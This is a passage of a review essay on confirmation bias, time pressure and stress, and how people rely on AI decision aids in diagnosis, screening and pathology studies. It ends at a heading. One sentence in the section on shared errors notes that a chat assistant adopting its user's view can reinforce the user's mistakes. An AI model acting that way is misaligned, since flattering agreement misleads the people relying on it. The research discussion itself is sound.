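People's confidence in their view seems to be part of why they discount evidence against it. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) showed people a cloud of moving dots and asked whether the dots were moving left or right overall. Participants then saw a second cloud, which always moved in the correct direction, and answered again. On some trials, the researchers added dots moving in the wrong direction and balanced them with more dots moving in the correct one. This raised people's confidence by about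 2.4 percentage points without making them more accurate.

Among the 28 people in the first experiment, those whose confidence rose most also had the largest drop in how often they changed their minds. This is weaker evidence of cause than a difference between the two kinds of trial would be, because it compares people, who may differ in other ways.

A second experiment, with 23 people, used the drift diffusion model to test how confidence in the first answer affected the second round. A confident person might begin the second round closer to the threshold for their first answer, which can be reasonable because the first cloud was evidence too. Confidence might also change the drift rate, so that new evidence counts for more when it agrees with the first answer and for less when it disagrees. Rollwage and colleagues treat only the change in drift rate as clear confirmation bias. They found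 both effects, and the change in drift rate was larger. A third experiment recorded the brain activity of 25 people. After confident decisions, the brain's response to confirming evidence grew stronger, while its response to disconfirming evidence largely disappeared.

In this task, contrary evidence always followed a wrong first answer, so a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistake and the poor use of the second cloud. But lapses would normally leave people unsure, and the loss was greatest after confident errors.

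The brain may still register evidence that people fail to use. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* found no sign that an earlier choice made the brain's record of later evidence less precise. The choice instead affected how much of that record people used in their next judgement. This fits the house-price experiment, where people remembered the disagreement well but hardly acted on it.

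### Does urgency make it worse?

Ask and Pär Anders Granhag put some of the investigators in the homicide study under time pressure. All the investigators rated the case, read the witness statement and rated the case again. Those with enough time changed their view to fit the statement, while those in a hurry kept their original view. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a reason to expect time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. But the hurried investigators ignored the statement whether it supported or contradicted their view. They may have been neglecting all new evidence, as one would expect from people who stop sooner, rather than especially resisting evidence against their view.

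Rosbach and colleagues also describe two experiments on time pressure that had different results. Hernandez and Preston found that a clock timer increased confirmation bias in legal judgement. Salman and colleagues studied software testers, who can either check that a program meets its specification (a confirmatory test) or try to make it fail. Time pressure did not significantly increase the testers' use of confirmatory tests.

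*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* gives another reason not to blame haste for every biased error. Researchers tried to bias medical residents towards particular wrong diagnoses and mostly failed. When residents did give one of those diagnoses, they took 115 seconds on average, the same as for correct diagnoses. There were only 28 such errors, so the comparison is rough.

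Threat can have the opposite effect to a deadline. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, told 19 people that they would have to give a speech to a panel of judges at the end of the session, and gave them hard arithmetic problems. A control group of 16 expected to write an essay that nobody would judge. Everyone then estimated their own risk of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary or card fraud, saw the average risk for people like them, and estimated again. The control group took in good news (that a risk was lower than they had thought) better than bad news. The threatened group took in more of the bad news than the control group did, so this difference disappeared.

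Garrett and colleagues then tested 28 firefighters on duty in Colorado. The more anxious firefighters also took in more of the bad news, and some of the analysis suggested that they took in less of the good news. The firefighters' anxiety varied naturally, so this part of the study can't establish that anxiety was the cause.

| Experiment | Source of urgency | What researchers measured | Effect |
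|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and Granhag, investigators | Time pressure | Change of view after a witness statement | Hurried people kept their first view |
| Hernandez and Preston, legal judgement | Clock timer | Confirmation bias | Increased |
| Salman and colleagues, software testers | Time pressure | Choice of confirmatory tests | No significant change |
| Garrett and colleagues, laboratory volunteers | Threat of a judged speech | Use of good and bad news about own risks | More use of bad news |

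The findings may conflict partly because the studies tested different things. A deadline leaves less time to consider new evidence, but the threatened volunteers had as long for each estimate as the control group. The software experiment was about how testers search for evidence, and testers who already favour confirmatory tests may have little room to favour them more. The investigators did not have to search for evidence because the researchers gave it to them.

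Contrary evidence can be either bad news or good news. If an emergency doctor hopes a patient has only a chest infection, signs of a clot are both contrary evidence and bad news, and a sense of threat might help the doctor take them seriously. If the doctor already fears a clot, a clean ultrasound is contrary evidence but good news. A sense of threat may not help in that case, and the firefighters' results hint that it could make matters worse. An air-defence crew that suspects an attack is in a similar position when a report suggests the aircraft is harmless.

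The kind of emotion people feel may also affect how they respond to evidence against their view. In an experiment reported by Ask, 61 criminal investigators recalled an event from their work that had made them angry or sad, then assessed an assault case. On a nine-point scale, sad investigators rated the suspect's probable guilt at 7.4 if a witness supported the case against him and 5.4 if the witness contradicted it. For angry investigators the ratings were 6.7 and 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no neutral group, so anger may have made investigators less responsive to the evidence, or sadness may have made them more responsive.

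### Can discounting be rational?

Keeping one's view after seeing contrary evidence is often correct. A doctor who is 99% sure that a patient has a clot puts the odds at 99 to 1. If a clean ultrasound is eight times likelier without a clot than with one, that result lowers the odds to about 12 to 1, and the doctor should still be 93% sure. An observer might call the doctor stubborn, even though the doctor has given the result its full weight. A strong prior belief justifies keeping a conclusion, but not treating the evidence against it as weaker than it is.

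Doubting the source can be rational too. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that an attack will come from the south. A new informant is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or worthless, meaning right half the time. The informant reports that the attack will come from the north. Good informants seldom report something so improbable, so the chance that this one is good falls from 50% to about 26%. If the informant had said south, that chance would have risen to about 62%. By the same reasoning, the investigators who trusted the contradicting witness less weren't necessarily biased.

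The analyst should still change the forecast. Averaged over both kinds of informant, a report of "north" has a 70% chance if the attack will come from the north and a 30% chance if it will come from the south. The analyst's odds on a southern attack should therefore fall from 9 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1, or 79%. That calculation already includes the possibility that the informant is worthless. An analyst who first uses the report to lower the probability that the informant is reliable to 26%, then uses that figure to weigh the same report, counts the same doubt twice and lowers the forecast only to about 85%.

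When a source is unreliable, analysts can reasonably change their view only slightly, but they can rarely justify ignoring the report altogether. Deception is an exception, since an enemy may plant a false report to mislead them. Even then, analysts need a reason to suspect the report other than that it contradicts their view. In Tolcott's study, analysts with opposite forecasts each gave less weight to the reports that contradicted their own forecast.

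The objection applies less to the best laboratory work. In the dots experiments, the second cloud was always correct, and the analysis separated the legitimate influence of the first cloud from the distorted use of the second. In the house-price experiment, participants believed they had the same partner whether that partner agreed or disagreed.

Shah and colleagues raised a similar challenge to research on good and bad news. They argued that the methods used to show that people take in good news more readily than bad were flawed, and that the effect might not be real. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reported that the effect persisted in three further tests and found fault with the critics' own methods. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, compared people's answers with those of a simulated reasoner that followed Bayes' rule,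 and found that only the people took in good news more readily than bad.

People can also give up a view too easily. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, tested 43 US Army officers on battlefield problems. The officers tended to hold on to a hypothesis for too long on some problems and drop it too readily on others. An aid that simply pushed such officers to change their minds more often would help with some problems and do damage with others.

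### What an experiment has to control

Researchers can show that someone discounted contrary evidence if they know how strong it was and what the person believed beforehand. To show confirmation bias, they also need to test confirming evidence of the same strength, because the person may underweight all evidence, whichever side it supports. The psychologist Ward Edwards showed in 1968 that people tend to revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, which is called conservatism.

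Researchers should use odds to compare how people respond to supporting and contrary evidence, because percentages can mislead. If a doctor is 80% sure, a finding that multiplies the odds by eight should raise the estimate to 97%, a gain of 17 points, while one that divides the odds by eight should lower it to 33%, a loss of 47. A doctor who gains 17 points from the first finding and loses 30 from the second may look more responsive to contrary evidence, but is underweighting it.

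Assigning people's first view at random helps to distinguish confirmation bias from a general lean towards one conclusion. In another of Ask's experiments, 50 investigators and 68 students each received one of two hypotheses about a homicide and then read the same evidence. The students interpreted the evidence to fit the hypothesis they had been given, while the investigators found it incriminating under both. If every investigator had started from the hypothesis that the suspect was guilty, this lean towards guilt would have looked like confirmation bias.

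Researchers also have to distinguish confirmation bias from anchoring in experiments. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* attributes the two to different mental processes, but both can keep a doctor's conclusion close to the first diagnosis. To tell them apart, researchers have to record which information people ask for, how they rate each item, and how much each item changes their belief.

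To test the effect of urgency, researchers would also have to vary the deadline and the threat separately, so that some people face both, some face only one and some face neither. They would need contrary evidence that is alarming in some cases and reassuring in others, and a memory test to check that people under a deadline had time to read it.

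## Do hurried people rely on AI more, and is that a mistake?

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people rely more on machines when hurried, and those who do may be right to do so. Some researchers nonetheless treat the effect as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI in their work, uses the effect to test the measure. If the measure is sound, programmers with one hour to build a web application should get higher reliance scores than programmers with four.

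### When more reliance is justified

Suppose the emergency doctor has to judge whether each of 1,000 patients has a clot. The doctor is right 90% of the time when unhurried but only 70% when hurried. An aid that answers yes or no is right 85% of the time in both cases. If the doctor and the aid make their mistakes independently, an unhurried doctor will disagree with the aid about 220 patients. The doctor will be right about 135 of them and the aid about 85, so the doctor should normally keep to the first answer. A hurried doctor will disagree with the aid about 360 patients. The aid will be right about 255 of them, so the doctor should normally switch to its answer.

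The same reasoning applies to any choice between two answers. When two advisers who make independent errors disagree, the one with the better record is more likely to be right. The doctor might still reject the better adviser's answer if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, such as when an unnecessary drug could kill the patient.

A hurried doctor who always followed the aid would correct 255 wrong answers and change 105 right answers to wrong ones, so total mistakes would fall from 300 to 150. A researcher who counted only the 105 errors of commission would wrongly conclude that the aid did harm. Whether those errors count as overreliance depends on whether the doctor could have detected them in the time available.

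To judge the effect of hurry, researchers need to know how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. If both rates rise, people are following the aid more, which helps if the aid is better than they are. If people accept more wrong advice but no more right advice, they have become worse at telling right advice from wrong.

### Evidence that hurried people rely more

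In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Hurried participants depended on the aid more than those with time to evaluate its recommendations. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was unreliable.

Time pressure can even help people who would otherwise rely on an aid too little. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People in a hurry complied with it and did at least as well as the aid. In the paper's own experiment, this benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find, because people who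 can find the targets themselves have less to gain from complying.

A larger experiment shows how much of the extra reliance can come from people's own judgement getting worse. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

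The published averages imply that people's first answers were right about 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10. With the system's help, accuracy rose to 77.6% and 79.8%. The gain was largest under the tightest limit, at about 15 percentage points compared with 12 at 10 seconds. People also changed their answer more often at 2 seconds, on 17.7% of pairs compared with 14.8% at 10 seconds.

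Much of this extra switching could have happened without people trusting the system more. Hua and colleagues point out that less accurate first answers conflict with an accurate system more often, which gives people more chances to switch. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that people switched in about half of their disagreements with the system after 2 seconds, and in slightly fewer than half after 10.

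The participants should have switched to the system's answer far more often. The system was right in roughly nine out of ten disagreements, and anyone who always copied it would have scored 92.3%. The participants relied on it too little under every time limit, and they could have gained most from relying on it more when they had seen the faces for only 2 seconds.

Hua and colleagues also predicted that hurried people would accept more of the system's mistakes, but found no significant increase. The test was weak because the system made only two mistakes under each time limit. On the pairs it got wrong, seeing its answer cut people's accuracy by 44% of its starting level when they had 2 seconds, 45% when they had 5 and 31% when they had 10. A test with more system mistakes might show that the difference is real.

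Whether people switched to the system's answer seems to have depended more on their own doubts than on any ability to spot bad advice. When their first answer was a guess, they switched on 30% of pairs where the system was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had been sure, they switched on 6.7% of pairs, whether the system was right or wrong.

### An experiment that found no extra reliance

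Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants uncovered each image a piece at a time with the mouse, and had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time gave its verdict before the image appeared.

The shorter time limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%. The aid did not detectably reduce this loss, and Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that hurried people relied on it more. On average, people were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it. The aid was no more accurate than they were, so they had little reason to rely on it.

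An aid with an overall accuracy of 85% can also be much more reliable in some of its messages than in others. The number of errors that Rieger and colleagues built into the aid implies that its all-clears were right 96% of the time and its alarms only 78%. Hurried participants would have done well to trust the all-clears and spend their time on bags that set off the alarm. These percentages depend on half the bags containing a weapon. In an airport, where very few do, a far larger share of the alarms would be false.

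### Accepting right and wrong advice

In some experiments, people followed more bad advice when hurried but still benefited more from the AI. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of rules. The best medicine scored 1, a suboptimal one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI's recommendations averaged 0.70.

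In the main experiment, 316 participants each worked for 20 minutes. Some had no timers, while others saw one timer for the whole session and another that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or suboptimal. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation together with the question, the timers raised overreliance from 41% to 59%.

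These people's average score barely fell, from 0.77 without timers to 0.74 with them, although their time per question dropped from 76 seconds to 41. People who had no AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The advantage of having the AI therefore roughly doubled, from 0.11 to 0.23, even though people copied more of its mistakes. The groups without AI were small, so the size of this change is uncertain. The measure of overreliance also somewhat overstates the problem, because it counts suboptimal medicines that earned half marks and mistakes that people would have made without the AI.

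Haduong and Smith (2024) reported less encouraging results in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Some people also saw an explanation of the advice. Everyone judged some reviews under ordinary conditions, with a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer, and others with the bonus available only for the first 30 seconds.

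Among people who saw explanations, the time limit led them to correct fewer of their own mistakes when the AI was right and to keep fewer of their right answers when it was wrong. It seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad. If it had simply made them follow the AI more, they would have corrected more of their mistakes.

This evidence is not strong, because time pressure and penalties significantly predicted overall accuracy but did not significantly predict either measure of how people used the advice. Haduong and Smith had also chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which made its advice no better than chance in a choice between two answers. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. The time limit also did not force people to rush, since they spent about 20 of the 30 seconds they had on each review. One participant reported simply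 going with the AI's decision in the timed cases.

Hurried people may also miss more of an aid's mistakes. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, people managed uninhabited vehicles with automated advice. Those who had 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice detected fewer of its errors than those who had 25, according to *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

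### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how good people were without help, how good the aid was, and whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer.

| Experiment | People without the aid | Aid | Advice shown | Effect of time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, faces | 68% after 10 seconds, 63% after 2 | 92% | After a first answer | More switching and a larger gain |
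| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | 88% on average | 85% | Before the image | No sign of more dependence |
| Swaroop and colleagues, puzzles | Score of 0.66 without timers, 0.51 with them | 0.70 | With the question | Overreliance rose from 41% to 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, puzzles | As above | 0.70 | After a first answer | Overreliance rose from 36% to 44% |
| Haduong and Smith, reviews | 55% in earlier research | 50% | After a first answer | Lower overall accuracy |

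Under pressure, people relied more on an aid that was clearly more accurate than they were, but not on one that was slightly less accurate. They would do the same if they calculated the odds, but they probably don't. In the drone task, they depended more on the aid even when it was unreliable, and performed worse as a result.

A small experiment suggests that time pressure can also make people less averse to weak advice from an AI. In van Rossum's (2025) master's thesis, *Under Pressure*, 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. With enough time, people tended to go against the 60% advice when it came from an AI. Time pressure reduced this aversion but did not make people rely more on the AI's 80% advice. If there were only two possible answers, going against the 60% advice was a mistake, because it was right more often than not,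 and time pressure reduced that mistake.

**Time to check the advice.** Rieger and colleagues suggest that the much tighter limits in earlier studies may have forced people to depend on the aid. The timings partly support this. Unhurried people typically take 5 to 6 seconds to compare two faces, so a 2-second view cuts their time by more than half. In the luggage experiment, people given 10 seconds took about 3 seconds to find a weapon and about 6.5 to decide correctly that there was none, so a 5-second limit still left time to find many of the weapons.

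But reliance can rise without a strict time limit. The 60-second timer in the alien experiment was only a suggested limit, and not far below the 76 seconds that people with the AI's recommendation took without a timer. Checking the AI's recommendation meant working through several rules, and even mild pressure may make people skip a tedious check.

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether the effect of time pressure depends on when people see the AI's recommendation. Timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when people saw the recommendation with the question, but by only 8 when they had to answer before seeing it.

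Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, also compared showing advice before and after people inspected the material, using two luggage-screening experiments with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. When the advice came first, the shorter limit reduced performance whether or not people had an aid. When people inspected the bag first, the shorter limit reduced performance only for those without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, whereas it had with the reliable aid in the drone task. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so there was room for improvement.

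The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision people have to rush. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to study a problem before answering from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of having longer before the first answer depended on the task.

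Hurried people may stick with the first answer they have, whether it came from the aid or from themselves, because that is quickest. This would explain most of these results. A rushed first look can still make people switch answers more often, because they are less confident in what they saw. Hua and colleagues limited only the time for viewing the faces and let participants reconsider for as long as they liked.

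The explanation is incomplete. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure raised pathologists' average reliance on the AI's advice from 0.48 to 0.54, even though they gave their own estimates before seeing the AI's.

An emergency doctor who is short of time could rely on an AI aid too little or too much, depending on whether she sees its advice before or after making her own judgement. If she hurriedly decides that a patient has a clot, and then has only seconds to read the aid's warning that there is none, she may rely on the aid too little. If she sees the aid's diagnosis as she arrives at the bedside, she may rely on it too much.

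Emergencies often combine high stakes with short deadlines, but the two can affect people in opposite ways. In another part of their experiment, Haduong and Smith fined participants 80 cents for each wrong answer. People spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice than under ordinary conditions, although their accuracy hardly changed. No one faced both the penalty and the time limit, so the experiment can't show which would have the stronger effect.

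Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack, with either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. In some scenarios an attack was clearly right or clearly wrong. Others were dilemmas, in which an attack could kill enemies but also harm civilians, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly right, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the deadline or the AI's advice on these decisions.

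The AI and the time pressure both made people feel less responsible for their decisions. On a scale from −100 to 100, average ratings fell from 75 without the AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with 4. Salatino and colleagues connect this to overreliance, but people can feel less responsible for a decision without deciding differently. They also don't report how accurate the AI was or how often people followed it when it was wrong.

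### Differences between people

Some people check advice carefully while others mostly copy it, and an average can hide this difference. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they agreed with bad recommendations. People who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second, with or without timers. They also answered faster.

Only the people who overrelied less scored higher with the AI than both the AI alone and people working without it. Some of this gap is inevitable, since anyone who copies more wrong answers will score lower. But Swaroop and colleagues found much the same result when they grouped people by their overreliance in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second half.

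Under time pressure, seeing the AI's recommendation before or after answering mattered more for people who overrelied on it. On hard questions, they scored about 55% when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they answered first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the recommendation first. This comparison was exploratory, but it gives some reason to consider decision aids that adapt to their users.

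Predicting who will overrely on AI is harder. Swaroop and colleagues asked participants about their personality, their enjoyment of thinking and how well they performed under time pressure, and found no significant link between the answers and overreliance. They asked only a few questions about each trait, so they could have missed a real link.

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, had more success with a questionnaire based on Janis and Mann's work on how people cope with difficult decisions. In their experiment, 810 people judged whether statements about food were facts or myths, and could choose to see ChatGPT's answers and explanations. People who tended to leave decisions to others were more likely to look at the answers, spent less time on the explanations and reported relying on ChatGPT more. People who tended to search carefully before deciding spent longer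 on the explanations. The experiment had no deadline, so it doesn't show whether time pressure makes careful people copy the AI's answers or mainly affects those who already prefer to let someone else decide.

The effects of a deadline may also outlast it. In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on recommendations shown with the question was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. But people who began without timers worked much faster in their second untimed block than in their first, apparently because they had learned to work quickly in the timed block between them. An emergency department that measures how staff use an aid during a quiet shift may therefore be observing habits they formed when it was busy.

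### Stress without a deadline

Nearly all of this research uses time limits, but most of it doesn't separately induce stress or measure it. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (McGuire and Bernkopf, 2023) is an exception. In that study, 80 people at a US naval college, nearly all on active military service, took either the Trier Social Stress Test or a non-stressful version of it. Cortisol and reported anxiety rose in the stressed group.

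Participants then tried to predict the next number in a pattern, saw an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. They worked with two AIs. They had heard that both were right about 90% of the time, but one was right only 60% of the time. Everyone earned money for right answers, but only half knew this while they worked.

Stress had no significant overall effect on how often people followed an AI that disagreed with them. Both stressed and unstressed participants followed the better AI more often, so stress did not stop them from learning which one to trust. Among the 63 men, those who didn't know about the payments followed the better AI less when stressed, while stressed men who did know about them followed it most. The combined effect of stress, payment and the AI's accuracy was only just statistically significant, and it appeared only when McGuire and Bernkopf analysed the men separately.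 Still, it conflicts with the assumption that stress always makes people rely on AI more.

Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, used a weaker method. They asked 36 people to spend three minutes imagining themselves in a COVID-19 emergency of low, medium or high severity, and then to use an AI adviser to plan for life in quarantine. People in the high-severity scenario trusted the AI less than those in the low-severity one (3.7 versus 4.7 out of 7), but how often they took its advice did not differ significantly.

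When choosing supplies for a group, the stressed people accepted 55% of the suggestions that differed from their own choice, compared with 30% for those in the mildest scenario. With 12 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Several stressed participants said in interviews that they thought the AI would know most people's needs better than they did. The choices had no right answers, so Yang and colleagues could not test whether following the AI was wise.

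Stress might matter more when time is also short. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* summarises a study of 42 people who made decisions without an AI. Acute stress had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions unless they were also under time pressure. Neither of the stress experiments with an AI adviser tested stress and time pressure together, the combination an emergency doctor is most likely to face.

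## What happens when the AI agrees or disagrees with a person's first view?

If an emergency doctor has already formed a view on whether a patient has a clot and the AI disagrees, one of them must be wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both can make the same mistake, and their separate accuracy rates don't show how often that happens.

### Shared errors

Suppose the doctor's first view is right for 80 of 100 patients and the AI is right for 85. The table compares the results if the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently with the results if both are wrong about 10 of the patients.

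| Doctor's first view | AI | What the doctor sees | Patients, independent errors | Patients, 10 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Agreement | 68 | 75 |
| Right | Wrong | Disagreement | 12 | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Disagreement | 17 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Agreement | 3 | 10 |

If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, they disagree about 29 patients, and the AI contradicts 17 of the doctor's 20 mistakes. If they share 10 errors, they disagree about 15 patients, and the AI contradicts 10 of the 20 mistakes. A doctor who settled every disagreement correctly would be right about 97 patients in the first case and 90 in the second, although the AI is equally accurate in both.

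Agreement should also reassure the doctor less when the doctor and the AI tend to make the same errors. If their errors are independent, the doctor is right in 68 of the 71 cases where the AI agrees, or 96%. If they share 10 errors, the doctor is right in 75 of the 85 cases where the AI agrees, or 88%. A doctor who wrongly assumes independence will be too confident after the AI agrees.

Real diagnoses show this kind of overlap. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, report 1,508 diagnoses by 109 clinicians, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians diagnosed each lesion on their own, then again at least two weeks later with an AI that explained its answer.

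| Clinician's first diagnosis | AI | Cases | Clinician changed the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 58 (7%) |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 64 (44%) |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 199 (55%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 19 (13%) |

In Wies and colleagues' study, the clinicians and the AI were wrong on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Clinicians were wrong in 34% of cases and the AI in 20%, so independent errors would have coincided in about 100 cases, but they coincided in 150. The AI was wrong about twice as often when the clinician was wrong (29%) as when the clinician was right (15%). Wies and colleagues describe the correctness of the clinicians and the AI as independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's, but a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma can still mislead both.

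People may prefer an AI that makes the same errors they do. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate one that made different errors. Some of this extra agreement is inevitable, since an AI that errs as people do will more often give the answer they had already reached. But if a hospital chose between the two systems by how often its doctors agreed with them, it would pick the one that caught fewer of the doctors' mistakes. A chat assistant that adopts its user's view can also create shared errors, even if it would have answered a neutral question correctly.

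### False confirmation

Researchers call it false confirmation when an AI makes the same mistake as a person and so strengthens it. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with 11 physicians who diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children while thinking aloud. They first gave a diagnosis without the AI, then could revise it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. Rosenbacke set the AI to be wrong 40% of the time.

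The physicians' accuracy rose from 50% without the AI to 53% with its answer and 57% with the explanation. When the AI disagreed with them, they tried to work out why. When it agreed with a wrong diagnosis, they became more confident, and almost none changed it. Rosenbacke attributes two thirds of the study's errors to such cases.

That share depends heavily on the study design. With physicians wrong half the time and an AI wrong 40% of the time, both would be wrong in 20% of cases even if their errors were independent. In the skin-lesion study, where the AI was right 80% of the time, 131 of the clinicians' 413 final wrong diagnoses (32%) were errors they had shared with the AI and kept.

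The AI also did not cause all of these errors. Rosenbacke counts them as a loss of accuracy, but the physicians were wrong before they saw any advice. The AI's agreement does harm only if they would otherwise have corrected themselves. To measure that harm, researchers would need a comparison group that reconsiders the same cases without advice. In the skin-lesion study, clinicians abandoned 7% of the diagnoses that both they and the AI had got right, which suggests that a second look alone can change some answers. It is unknown how many of the 150 shared errors they would have corrected without the AI's agreement.

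There is better evidence that AI advice can raise confidence whether or not the advice is right. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, family doctors diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. When the output was wrong, their rate of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, but their confidence rose by 5.7 points. A doctor who has become more confident in a wrong diagnosis sees less reason to order another test.

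Shared errors are central to a debate about whether an AI can give a second medical opinion. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues describe two positions in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*. Kempt and Nagel would accept the AI's opinion unless it differs substantially from the first doctor's, in which case they would ask another doctor. Jongsma and Sand would ask another doctor either way.

Kempt and Nagel's rule saves a great deal of work. In the example of 100 patients, if the AI and the first doctor make errors independently, the rule sends 29 patients to a second doctor and misses 3 mistakes. If they share 10 errors, it sends only 15 and misses 10. But a second doctor may also make the same mistakes as the first, so Jongsma and Sand's rule would not necessarily catch all 10. Which rule is better depends on how accurate the AI and the second doctor are, and on which of them shares more of the first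 doctor's errors.

### The pathology experiment

The most detailed study of agreement, disagreement and time pressure is an experiment that Rosbach and colleagues analysed in several papers. They asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Pathologists make such estimates routinely, because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment.

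The participants judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI that showed its estimate, marked the cells it had detected, and gave an example of a tumour cell and a normal one. The AI was a working model, accurate on about half the images and often far from correct on the rest.

In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. These images blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

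Participants' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI than alone. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the time limit. But every participant worked alone first and then with the AI, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports how often participants reversed their judgement to match the AI's. An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Participants crossed to the AI's side in 67 of 560 estimates, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. The AI made their estimates more accurate on average, but these reversals did slightly more harm than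 good at the threshold.

The paper's 7% rate of automation bias is the 38 harmful reversals divided by all 560 estimates, including many where the AI was right and could not have caused such an error. The risk when the AI is wrong must therefore be higher than 7%. But some reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, since a pathologist's estimate could shift from 27% to 23% over two weeks and cross the threshold without it.

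Harmful reversals occurred 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. Rosbach and colleagues argue that time pressure made them more severe, because the final estimates in these cases were off by 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without. But the errors varied so widely that, with only 19 cases in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to relate people's final estimates to their first estimates and the AI's. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the first estimate's fell from 0.57 to 0.50, which they interpret as stronger anchoring on the AI.

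Participants gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This gap may overstate how well they could tell good advice from bad, because a person who has badly misjudged an image will often do better on a second look, and so move towards an accurate AI even without reading its advice. It is harder to explain the weight of 0.30 on bad advice by a second look, so that figure is among the better evidence in the experiment that the AI itself moved people's estimates.

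### Did agreement strengthen the pathologists' errors?

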